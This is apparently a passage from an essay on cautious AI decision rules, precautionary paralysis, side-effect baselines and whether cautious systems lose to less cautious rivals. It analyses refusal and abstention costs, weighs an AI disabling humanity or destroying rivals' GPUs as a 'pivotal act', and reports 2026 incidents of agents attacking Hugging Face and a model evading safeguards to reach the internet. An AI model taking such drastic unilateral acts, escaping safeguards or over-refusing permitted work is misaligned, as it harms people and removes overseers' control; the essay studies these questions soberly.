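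The system infers its readings of human values from what people do, which supports Unruh's reply. People who believe that causing harm is especially wrong still drive to the shops, so a reading that condemns the trip fits the evidence badly, while one with Unruh's restriction fits it well. The restriction allows ordinary acts but not the grief pill, whose possible harm to the bond with the dead is foreseeable.

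MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way out, which is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, because the expected benefits could then outweigh the unforeseeable harms. This would be extremely demanding for a person and a strange rule for a cautious machine. A medical AI that followed it could release an antibiotic only if it could show that doing so would improve the distant future.

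### Precautions that carry risks

The second premise is central to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, which many environmental laws and treaties contain. Sunstein accepts the principle's weak versions, which say that governments need not wait for certainty before they act against a threat. The strong version requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that this version forbids every course of action, including inaction.

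Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but keeps good drugs from people who may die without them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Banning genetically modified crops avoids a possible ecological harm but may keep cheaper, healthier food from people who need it. In each case the principle rules out both the activity and the restriction on it.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss others. They feel the loss of what they have more keenly than missed gains, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. A designer who scores inaction at 0 might likewise be overlooking the risks of inaction.

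Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* examines several replies from defenders of the principle. Some require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, but the conflict returns whenever evidence of the precaution's own harms also meets that standard. Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. On this view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria doesn't count against it. Steel sees no justification for ignoring such a serious harm, and Holm, in *Reply to Sandin*, also argues that attention to context does not remove the paralysis.

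Another reply is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. Steel objects that this cannot justify regulation, because a government that bans a chemical may cause harm by acting. This objection is weaker for an AI that only restrains itself, since refusing to release the pill is an omission, but it applies again if the AI stops a company from releasing the pill.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts worst-case choice to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avoid catastrophe and gives up little, and every alternative risks catastrophe. Steel thinks this avoids the contradiction but makes the principle nearly trivial, because most other decision rules agree in such easy cases. Gardiner's rule would not settle the grief pill case, since withholding the pill gives up 30 on the welfare reading. Steel prefers to make each precaution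 proportionate to its risk, though he says this idea needs more development before it can overcome the objection.

### Machines built on rules against harm

D'Alessandro considers AI systems built on deontological rules, which require or forbid kinds of acts for reasons other than their results alone. A designer might forbid any act with some chance of causing serious harm, but almost every act has some such chance, so the system could not act at all. Forbidding only acts whose risk exceeds a limit lets the system act, but the limit is arbitrary. The rule also doesn't help the system choose between two forbidden acts, so if it must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, it needs some other way to rank extinction as worse.

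He also argues that a system paralysed in this way might not simply do nothing. Suppose it concludes that creating new people is wrong, because the harms in their lives count for more than the benefits, and it expects its owners to use it to create vast numbers of them. If its rule is to minimise the wrongs it will ever commit, it might prefer to disable the roughly $10^{10}$ people alive rather than help create $10^{23}$ or more. If its rules forbid that, it might try to persuade people to stop having children. If it refuses to do anything, its owners will probably replace it.

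The approval rule blocks the drastic response, because disabling everyone would fail on all three readings in the example. But a system with no approved option still does something, and if its designers haven't specified what, they can't count on that behavior being harmless.

### When values leave options unranked

The paralysis might be a sign that human values do not rank every pair of options. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues for this from impossibility theorems in ethics, which show that some attractive principles cannot all be true. He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about how to compare populations.

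| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at welfare 100 | 100,000 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 |

Population A is small and flourishing, while population C is huge and its members' lives are barely worth living. Population B seems at least as good as A, because everyone in A would be better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because its total welfare is higher and equally shared. But A seems better than C. These judgements form a cycle, so no complete ranking can respect all of them.

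Eckersley suggests a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. We can get one from a set of readings of human values by having the system rank x above y only when every reading does. He proves that leaving a single judgement in the circle open is not enough. If we keep "B is at least as good as A" and "C is better than B", it follows that C is better than A. This settles the comparison we meant to leave open and contradicts the third judgement, so at least two of the comparisons must stay open.

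Eckersley obtains a similar result for a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the n judgements in the circle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/n or more. With three judgements, the system's confidence in at least one of them cannot exceed about 67 per cent. His examples of these conflicts include near-term ones, such as software that helps a health service divide doctors' time between treatments that lengthen lives, improve them or help people to have children.

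He lists what an agent might do when it cannot rank its options, and says that none of the possibilities is ideal.

| Response | Result when the choice is between the pill and doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | The mourners go on grieving, though one reading objects |
| Ask for human supervision | An overseer decides, perhaps by guessing |
| Choose at random | The system releases the pill half the time |
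| Treat the options as equally good | Any small advantage, such as a lower price, can decide |
| Search for a clearly better option | It might find something that every reading approves, such as the antibiotic |
| Do research to break the tie | The mourners wait for an answer that may not exist |

For systems that assign probabilities, Eckersley also suggests choosing the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by a set margin, and otherwise asking. With the weights used earlier, the pill has a 0.97 probability of being the better option, a lead of 94 percentage points, so a system with a 90-point margin would release it without asking. With equal weights, the lead is about 33 points, and the system would ask.

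Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others, unless those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof. If he is right, leaving options unranked would make powerful agents less likely to disempower others, in addition to representing human values more faithfully.

Some philosophers doubt that a precautionary rule is consistent even when it leaves options unranked. Peterson (2017) defended an earlier proof that the rule conflicts with other principles of choice in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, doubting that the proof could be extended to outcomes that nobody can compare, but Stewart has since extended it.

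Two operations that each kill 1 per cent of patients illustrate Stewart's first theorem. One cures 60 per cent and leaves 39 per cent with a limp, while the other cures 39 per cent and leaves 60 per cent with a limp. Under his version of the precautionary principle, both are acceptable because they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. But a rule that favours making better outcomes more likely accepts only the operation that cures more people. The approval rule avoids this conflict because it doesn't treat all permitted options as equally acceptable, so a system can still choose the better operation by its average score.

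### Four ways to let the system act

A designer can change the rule so that it always permits something. The table below applies four such changes to the choice between the pill and doing nothing. The last column applies them to the vaccination programme that scored 500, 300 and −1, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

| Change to the rule | Doing nothing | Grief pill | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
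| Keep the default unless an option beats it on every reading | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| Permit any option that no other option beats on every reading | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ignore objections smaller than 3 | Permitted | Refused | Permitted |
| Count only harms beyond those that inaction would bring | Permitted | Refused | Refused |

Keeping the default follows a 1986 proposal by the economist Truman Bewley. He described people who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is better under every set they consider. Under his inertia assumption, they leave the status quo only for an option they prefer in this sense. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 30 and 70 per cent would refuse an even-money bet either on or against rain.

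An AI can use different readings of human values in place of probabilities. The pill beats the default of doing nothing by 32 on welfare and 4 on autonomy but loses by 8 on attachment, so the system keeps the default. If the antibiotic became available, it would beat the default on every reading. This is in effect the original approval rule, with each reading's scores measured relative to the default.

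Under inertia, the system always has a permitted option, but it may have only one. The result can also depend on the order in which options arrive. Suppose a hospital can adopt one of two treatments, each better than present care on every reading of human values and each better than the other on some reading. Whichever it adopts first becomes the default, and the system never switches to the other. This violates path independence, a condition Stewart discusses, which requires that the order in which options are considered not affect the final choice.

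A system could permit any option that no other option beats on every reading. This rule satisfies that condition and always permits at least one option from a finite list. But it permits the pill, so it gives up the protection the approval rule was meant to provide. It can even lead to a result that is worse than the starting point on every reading. Suppose the system releases the pill and later considers withdrawing it. Withdrawal would leave mourners dependent on a drug they can't get, which scores −3, −1 and −1 on the three readings. The rule permits this because withdrawal scores −1 on the attachment reading, where the pill scores −8. If the system withdraws the pill, people are worse off on all three readings than if it had done nothing. The system can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse on every reading than one it passed up earlier.

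Ignoring small objections is the same as lowering the threshold, here from 0 to −3. Lowering the threshold gives the most sensible results in the table, but with any threshold other than 0 the results again depend on the units. Measuring attachment in units ten times as large would allow the pill. Small objections can also add up, since a thousand acts that each score −1 would all pass. The change helps only if the objection to inaction is small. If the system could stop an epidemic and did nothing, the objection would far exceed any limit meant for small ones.

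When every option fails, the system could fall back on worst-case choice. In the standing example it would do nothing, since −2 is better than −8, and in an epidemic it would vaccinate. But if the welfare reading scored inaction at −20, it would release the pill. A more extreme reading could justify something much worse. If a reading counts all future suffering as a loss the system failed to prevent, the worst score for inaction is extremely low, and D'Alessandro's AI that disables humanity could look like the cautious choice. A fallback for emergencies therefore needs limits, such as requiring human approval.

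### Which world to compare with

Counting only the harms that a system adds requires a baseline, a description of how things would be without those harms. In work first published in 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared three baselines for AI systems meant to avoid side effects.

If the baseline is the starting state, the system compares the world with how it was when the system began. In an epidemic that will kill 1,000 people, doing nothing then counts as 1,000 deaths. Vaccinating everyone might cause three deaths from side effects, so both options involve harm and the system is paralyzed again. This baseline also gives the system a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In the conveyor belt test, an agent trying to preserve the starting state has a reason to take the sushi away before the customer can eat it. Similarly, a medical AI might object when a mourner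 recovers on her own.

Using inaction as the baseline means comparing the world with how it would have been if the system had never acted, so the 1,000 deaths no longer count against the system. But if the system saves a patient who would have died, the patient's survival is a departure from the baseline, and the system could reduce that departure by letting the patient die after all. The vase test checks for the same mistake.

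Stepwise inaction compares each act with doing nothing at that moment, as attainable utility preservation does. Once the patient is cured, doing nothing leaves them alive, so the system has no reason to undo the cure. However, the baseline moves with every step. If the system released the pill last month and the harm is now growing, doing nothing today counts as harmless, so the system has no reason to recall the pill. Designers can have the system project the later effects of each act before it acts, but this accounts only for effects the system can foresee.

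A designer might want to hold the system responsible only for the results of its own past acts. That requires tracing which later events its acts caused. If MacAskill and Mogensen are right about how far the effects of a trip to the supermarket spread, those events would soon include almost everything that happens.

### When doing nothing is a poor excuse

Even if causing harm is much worse than allowing it, staying still can count as causing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow the example of a man thrown onto a woman by an earthquake. If he doesn't move, his weight will suffocate her, and it seems wrong to say that he merely lets her die. A medical AI that runs a hospital's ventilators is in a similar position. Its default action should be to continue routine care, because stopping would kill patients.

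Allowing a harm that the system didn't start usually counts against it, but less than causing one. Suppose a death it causes counts as much as 100 deaths it allows. Vaccination that causes three deaths and prevents 1,000 is then the better choice, because the three deaths count as much as 300 allowed deaths. A doctor allows few deaths, because she can't prevent most of them. If a superintelligence could prevent most of the roughly 60 million deaths each year and did nothing, it would be allowing those deaths. At the same weight, one year of inaction would be as bad as causing up to 600,000 deaths. On any view that gives some weight to allowed harms, inaction and delay get worse as the system becomes more capable. People also excuse inaction when helping would demand too much of the helper, but this excuse is weaker for a machine that may give up little by helping.

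The best defence of a privileged default is that an AI's inaction leaves people free to act. If the system declines to run a vaccination programme, doctors can still run one, whereas no one else can easily step in when a government declines to regulate. This defence works for the grief pill, because people can keep debating it and instruct the system later. It fails when only the system can act in time, for instance if an epidemic spreads before officials can meet.

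People could decide in advance which emergencies of this kind the system must respond to and which methods it may use. The system would then be allowed to vaccinate despite an objection of −1, and people who had time to consider that objection would have decided to override it. But they can list only the emergencies they have thought of, and a new kind of emergency may need a response that nobody has considered.

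## Whether a cautious system would lose to less cautious ones

The competitiveness objection is that a careless rival could cause an emergency that nobody listed in advance, or outgrow a cautious system without causing one. Abstaining makes a system slower or less capable than rivals that never abstain. This gap compounds, because a more capable system can earn more, buy more computing power and help to build its own successor. In the end, the careless systems either displace the careful ones or do some great harm that the careful ones are too weak to prevent.

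### How a small handicap grows

Suppose a rival doubles its capability every four months. After two years it has doubled six times and is 64 times as capable as when it started. A cautious system that starts at the same level and grows 10 per cent more slowly has doubled 5.4 times, which makes it about 42 times as capable. It reaches 64 times its starting capability less than three months later. The rival has to double ten times before it is twice as capable as the cautious system.

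Other handicaps behave differently. A single delay of six weeks leaves the system behind by a constant ratio. If capable systems speed up their own development, a slower rate does far more damage. One simple model makes growth proportional to the square of capability, so that a system starting at 1 has capability

$$x(t) = \frac{1}{1 - kt}$$

at time t, with k equal to 1 for the rival and 0.9 for the cautious system.

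| Handicap | Cautious system when the rival reaches 64 | When the rival reaches 128 |
|---|---|---|
| One delay of six weeks, steady doubling | 50 | 101 |
| 10 per cent slower, steady doubling | 42 | 79 |
| 10 per cent slower, growth feeds on itself | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, the rival doubles again before the cautious system has grown much. Nobody knows whether AI that improves AI would grow like this, and research would presumably run into limits on computing power or experiments at some point. The strength of the objection depends more on whether growth follows this pattern than on whether the handicap is 5 or 10 per cent.

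### A decisive act

Yudkowsky, who proposed conservative concepts, has also made the objection bluntly. In a list of dangers on the website of his institute, MIRI, he writes that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but it would not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He expects five other developers to have the power to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining it.

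He concludes that the first developers must use their AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. He calls a task that achieves this a pivotal use, and his example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He also argues that no weak pivotal use exists, because any system powerful enough to stop every other developer is dangerous if its builders have made a mistake.

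On this view, the cautious system's rule is a bigger problem than its slowness. It could be the most capable system in the world and still fail, because the rule would forbid the act that mattered. Disabling other people's computers by force is plainly bad on the autonomy reading, and conservative planning would also exclude it because nobody has done anything like it.

Whether the approval rule forbids the act depends on how it scores inaction. Suppose the act scores −20 on autonomy and is certain to work, and that human extinction scores −1,000 on every reading. If doing nothing counts as 0, the rule forbids the act however great the danger. If doing nothing is scored by what would be expected to happen, it scores −1,000p, where p is the chance that a rival kills everyone. The act is then better on autonomy whenever p is above 2 per cent, and presumably better on the other readings too.

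This result is uncomfortable because a system built to avoid drastic acts would be free to disarm every competitor based on a single estimate. People would find that estimate hard to check, and a slightly mistaken system could easily get it wrong. If designers want the rule to allow for such cases, they would do better to require human approval for any act of this kind, whatever the estimate.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that no weak act would be enough, but he doubts that a single developer should attempt a strong one. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for reaching the same outcome through many institutions, because a laboratory that plans to act alone creates dangerous relations with other laboratories and with armies. He admits that this requires solving many coordination problems and doesn't promise that humanity will solve them.

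*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* explains why scruples might be a handicap. In its scenario, several groups each have an AI that obeys orders and can improve itself. Any of them could tell its AI to hide, build strength and take over, and whoever does so first probably wins. A commenter replied that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group must also be able to act decisively. The post's author agreed that the same capabilities would allow both, but expected decent people to hesitate longer before risking mass destruction, so that the worst actor would move first.

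The post also describes ways to avoid this outcome. A handful of groups with similar values could act together, and nuclear powers have so far survived a comparable standoff, though only nine countries are involved. Both examples suggest that the number of rivals matters at least as much as their speed.

### Competing without deciding what to want

Christiano's version of the objection sets a standard for safety research. He wrote in 2017 that people can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, and that what matters is how much they give up. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources it uses up shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. A method that falls short of this can work only if everyone agrees to use it, which he thought would be hard within one country and harder between countries. He expected society to accept some loss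 of efficiency, but a larger loss would make agreement harder.

The approval rule looks bad by this standard if the share of contested options rises with capability, which it may well do. The most valuable options a superintelligence finds are likely to be new and to have wide effects, and such options are the most likely to be bad under some reading of human values. Christiano describes a related loss, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives reasons that no physicist can follow. People can either approve a design they don't understand, or refuse it and give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

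Christiano also made the best argument that a cautious system need not lose. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power. The name comes from game theory, where you can sometimes show that a player does at least as well as an opponent because the player could copy the opponent's strategy.

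An AI could compete without choosing a goal. It could keep its users safe, earn money for them and make sure they stay in control of it while taking no view on whether mourners ought to be free of grief. People could then settle that question when they were ready, with the resources to act on the answer.

Dai objected that an AI which respects its users' wishes also respects their mistakes, so it would do worse than a system that understood their real interests and pursued them directly, and careless or hostile systems could exploit the difference. Users often fail to understand complex strategies, for example, and they cannot copy a strategy they don't understand. He also accused Christiano of relying on two ideas of what users want, a narrow one when discussing safety, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday, and a broad one when discussing competitiveness, such as acquiring influence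 they could use later.

Christiano answered that he meant what people would want on reflection. A user may want the AI to acquire resources that will help without being able to tell which ones those are. The AI would judge the value of resources using everything its rivals know about them. This answers the point about complex strategies only by letting the AI act on its estimate of what people would conclude, and the approval rule exists because such estimates can conflict. Christiano also agreed that strategy-stealing fails if people hand their resources to an unaligned AI that looked like a good idea at the time.

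Some ways of gaining influence are also contested. The medical AI's options might look like this:

| Action | How it helps the system compete | Do all three readings approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair security holes in its own servers | Rivals can't steal or disable it | Yes |
| Sell the antibiotic | Income | Yes |
| Warn a regulator about a rival's dangerous product | May slow the rival | Probably |
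| Sell the grief pill before a rival does | Income and market share | No |
| Sabotage the rival's data centre | Stops the rival | No |

The system can do a lot to protect its position with the first three, but whether they are enough depends on whether defence is easier than attack. If it is, a system at 42 can hold out against a rival at 64. If whoever strikes first wins, a system that won't strike first may lose even when it is stronger than its rival.

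A cautious system can compete without settling contested values, but it can't make others wait until those values are settled. If a rival sells the grief pill to everyone, the customs of mourning may disappear even if the cautious system keeps its income and servers. The approval rule would not let the system stop the sale, just as it would not let it stop a company's scheduled release.

### What abstaining costs

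The handicap of 10 per cent was an assumption, and the real figure depends on how often a system abstains and whether it can do other work while it waits. In a project of 1,000 one-hour steps, ten might raise contested and irreversible questions that each take people a day to answer. The project would take 1,240 hours instead of 1,000 if the system stopped work during each wait, but it would lose almost no time if it could turn to other tasks.

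But a system that works 60 times faster finishes the 1,000 steps in about 17 hours, while people still need ten days to answer its questions, so the project takes about fifteen times as long as it would for a rival that never asks. As AI gets faster, abstaining therefore slows a system more relative to such a rival, even if it asks on the same share of steps. This disadvantage shrinks if the system asks less often as it learns, but that is least likely for contested questions. A designer can reduce the delay by having the system raise such questions early and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answers.

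Measurements of the drawbacks are available only for narrower safeguards. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), tested filters that block requests for help with weapons and similar dangers. The filters raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a newer design that refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing of the baseline it was compared with. Reductions that large in about a year support Christiano's hope that the drawbacks of safety can shrink.

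Hossain and colleagues' gate also reduced useful work only slightly when it had full records, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's separate check made most of their models more useful. Unselective caution reduced performance much more, as in the exploding bandit game.

None of these safeguards involved contested values. The filters look for dangers that people have already agreed to prevent, and the losses come from mistakenly blocking harmless requests. A rule that withholds the grief pill loses the pill's whole value on the welfare reading, and this loss doesn't shrink as the system's judgement improves. To know whether the approval rule is competitive, a designer would have to estimate the share of a system's growth that comes from options like the pill. If that share is 1 per cent, a rival whose capability doubles steadily would need about 100 doublings to become twice as capable as the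 cautious system, but only two if the share is half.

Rivals that never abstain can also break things, which loses customers, invites lawsuits and may force their owners to stop. This weakens the objection most where the damage is quick and visible. But a company that sells the pill may profit for years before anyone can say what people have lost, and on some readings of human values they will have lost nothing.

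### Whether Scientist AI would arrive in time

The dispute over LawZero's Scientist AI is about timing as well as capability. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. The interview summary, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), gives the critics' view that leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Bengio's system may come too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped for hundreds of millions with government help, but a model as large as the leading ones would need billions.

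Bengio argued that his method need not cost more than current ones, because it changes the training objective and the format of the data but can keep the same networks, most of the same data and the same ways of scaling up. He added that it might even produce more capable systems, because models that learn cause and effect should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Developers could start with a predictor that checks the actions of existing agents, and he was extending the method to build agents with the same guarantees.

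Wiblin doubted the claim about capability, saying that companies would be putting more money into the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies in fierce competition concentrate on small improvements to their existing methods. This reply partly concedes the objection, because if competition keeps companies from trying a method that might be better, it will be even harder to persuade them to adopt one that is a little worse.

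LawZero planned two kinds of test. One trains small models from scratch with the new objective and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other adapts existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. Until such comparisons support it, the claim that honesty need not reduce capability rests on theory.

Bengio was asked what happens if the work isn't finished in time. He said that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him, and that relying on a single approach would be foolish. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that the system will be ready. Using the predictor as a guardrail better addresses the worry about timing, because companies could add it to agents they already sell. The predictor would still have to predict the harms of an agent's plans, so it probably can't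 be far less capable than the agent.

One reader of the interview thought an army whose system fires the gun itself would have a clear advantage over an army whose system advises soldiers where to aim. Another expected most people to ask a truthful AI how to build superintelligence without asking whether they should. This reader expected some of those who did ask to go ahead even after hearing that their plan had an 88.5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, for fear that someone more reckless would get there first. If so, a cautious system could arrive in time and still change little.

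Bengio does not claim that his system removes this danger. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate one another. He also argues that middle-sized powers such as Canada and Britain could catch up with the leaders by specialising in safety.

### Developers under the same pressure

In 2026, AI companies had to choose between holding back and keeping up with competitors, as a cautious superintelligence might. Their choices are only indirect evidence about such a system, because they were developers' decisions about whether to train and release models, not an AI's own decision to abstain.

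The first case supports the objection. In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge like that fails in a close race, when people would most want it to hold.

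Later in the year, OpenAI did hold back. It announced in August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The suspension followed an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got round safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that, according to OpenAI, this pause set it back against competitors. But the pause also shows that weak safeguards can slow a developer down.

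On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing independent evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development, even if it meant sacrifices. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and President Trump was sceptical of the call.

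Companies can easily endorse a slower pace, so their later actions are better evidence. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, from November until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

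Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. If developers produce a new generation every six months and the wait adds its full length to each cycle, a company that waits 14 days falls one generation behind after about seven years. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A company that waited 90 days on its own would fall a generation behind in about 18 months. These are upper estimates of how quickly the company would fall behind, because it can still use its older models for research during the wait. The difference may explain why a company might adopt the short wait alone and ask for a law to impose the long one on everybody.

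OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raising the limit as safeguards improve. According to UA.News, the company suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text, though its chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this figure differently. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose to reckless ones. It has also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law may treat such an agreement between rivals as a cartel.

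Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. This is only weak evidence that investors did not object, because a broker recommended the shares on the same day and a major stock index added the company. Slowing down may also be in the leading companies' interest. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new model costs so much more than the last that investors will find it easier to see how the companies could make a profit if the race slows. Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has more to lose from a slowdown, and its chief executive rejected the call for one.

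Consistent with the arithmetic of the handicap, companies accepted delays of weeks voluntarily, while Amodei wrote that only law can secure wide compliance. Yudkowsky doubts that even wide compliance would be enough. In the MIRI list he argues that if all the powerful developers hold back together, they only postpone the danger, because chips and algorithms keep improving until weaker groups can build the same systems. A cautious AI would then have to be ready before those groups could build them, or governments would have to restrict chips and research as well.
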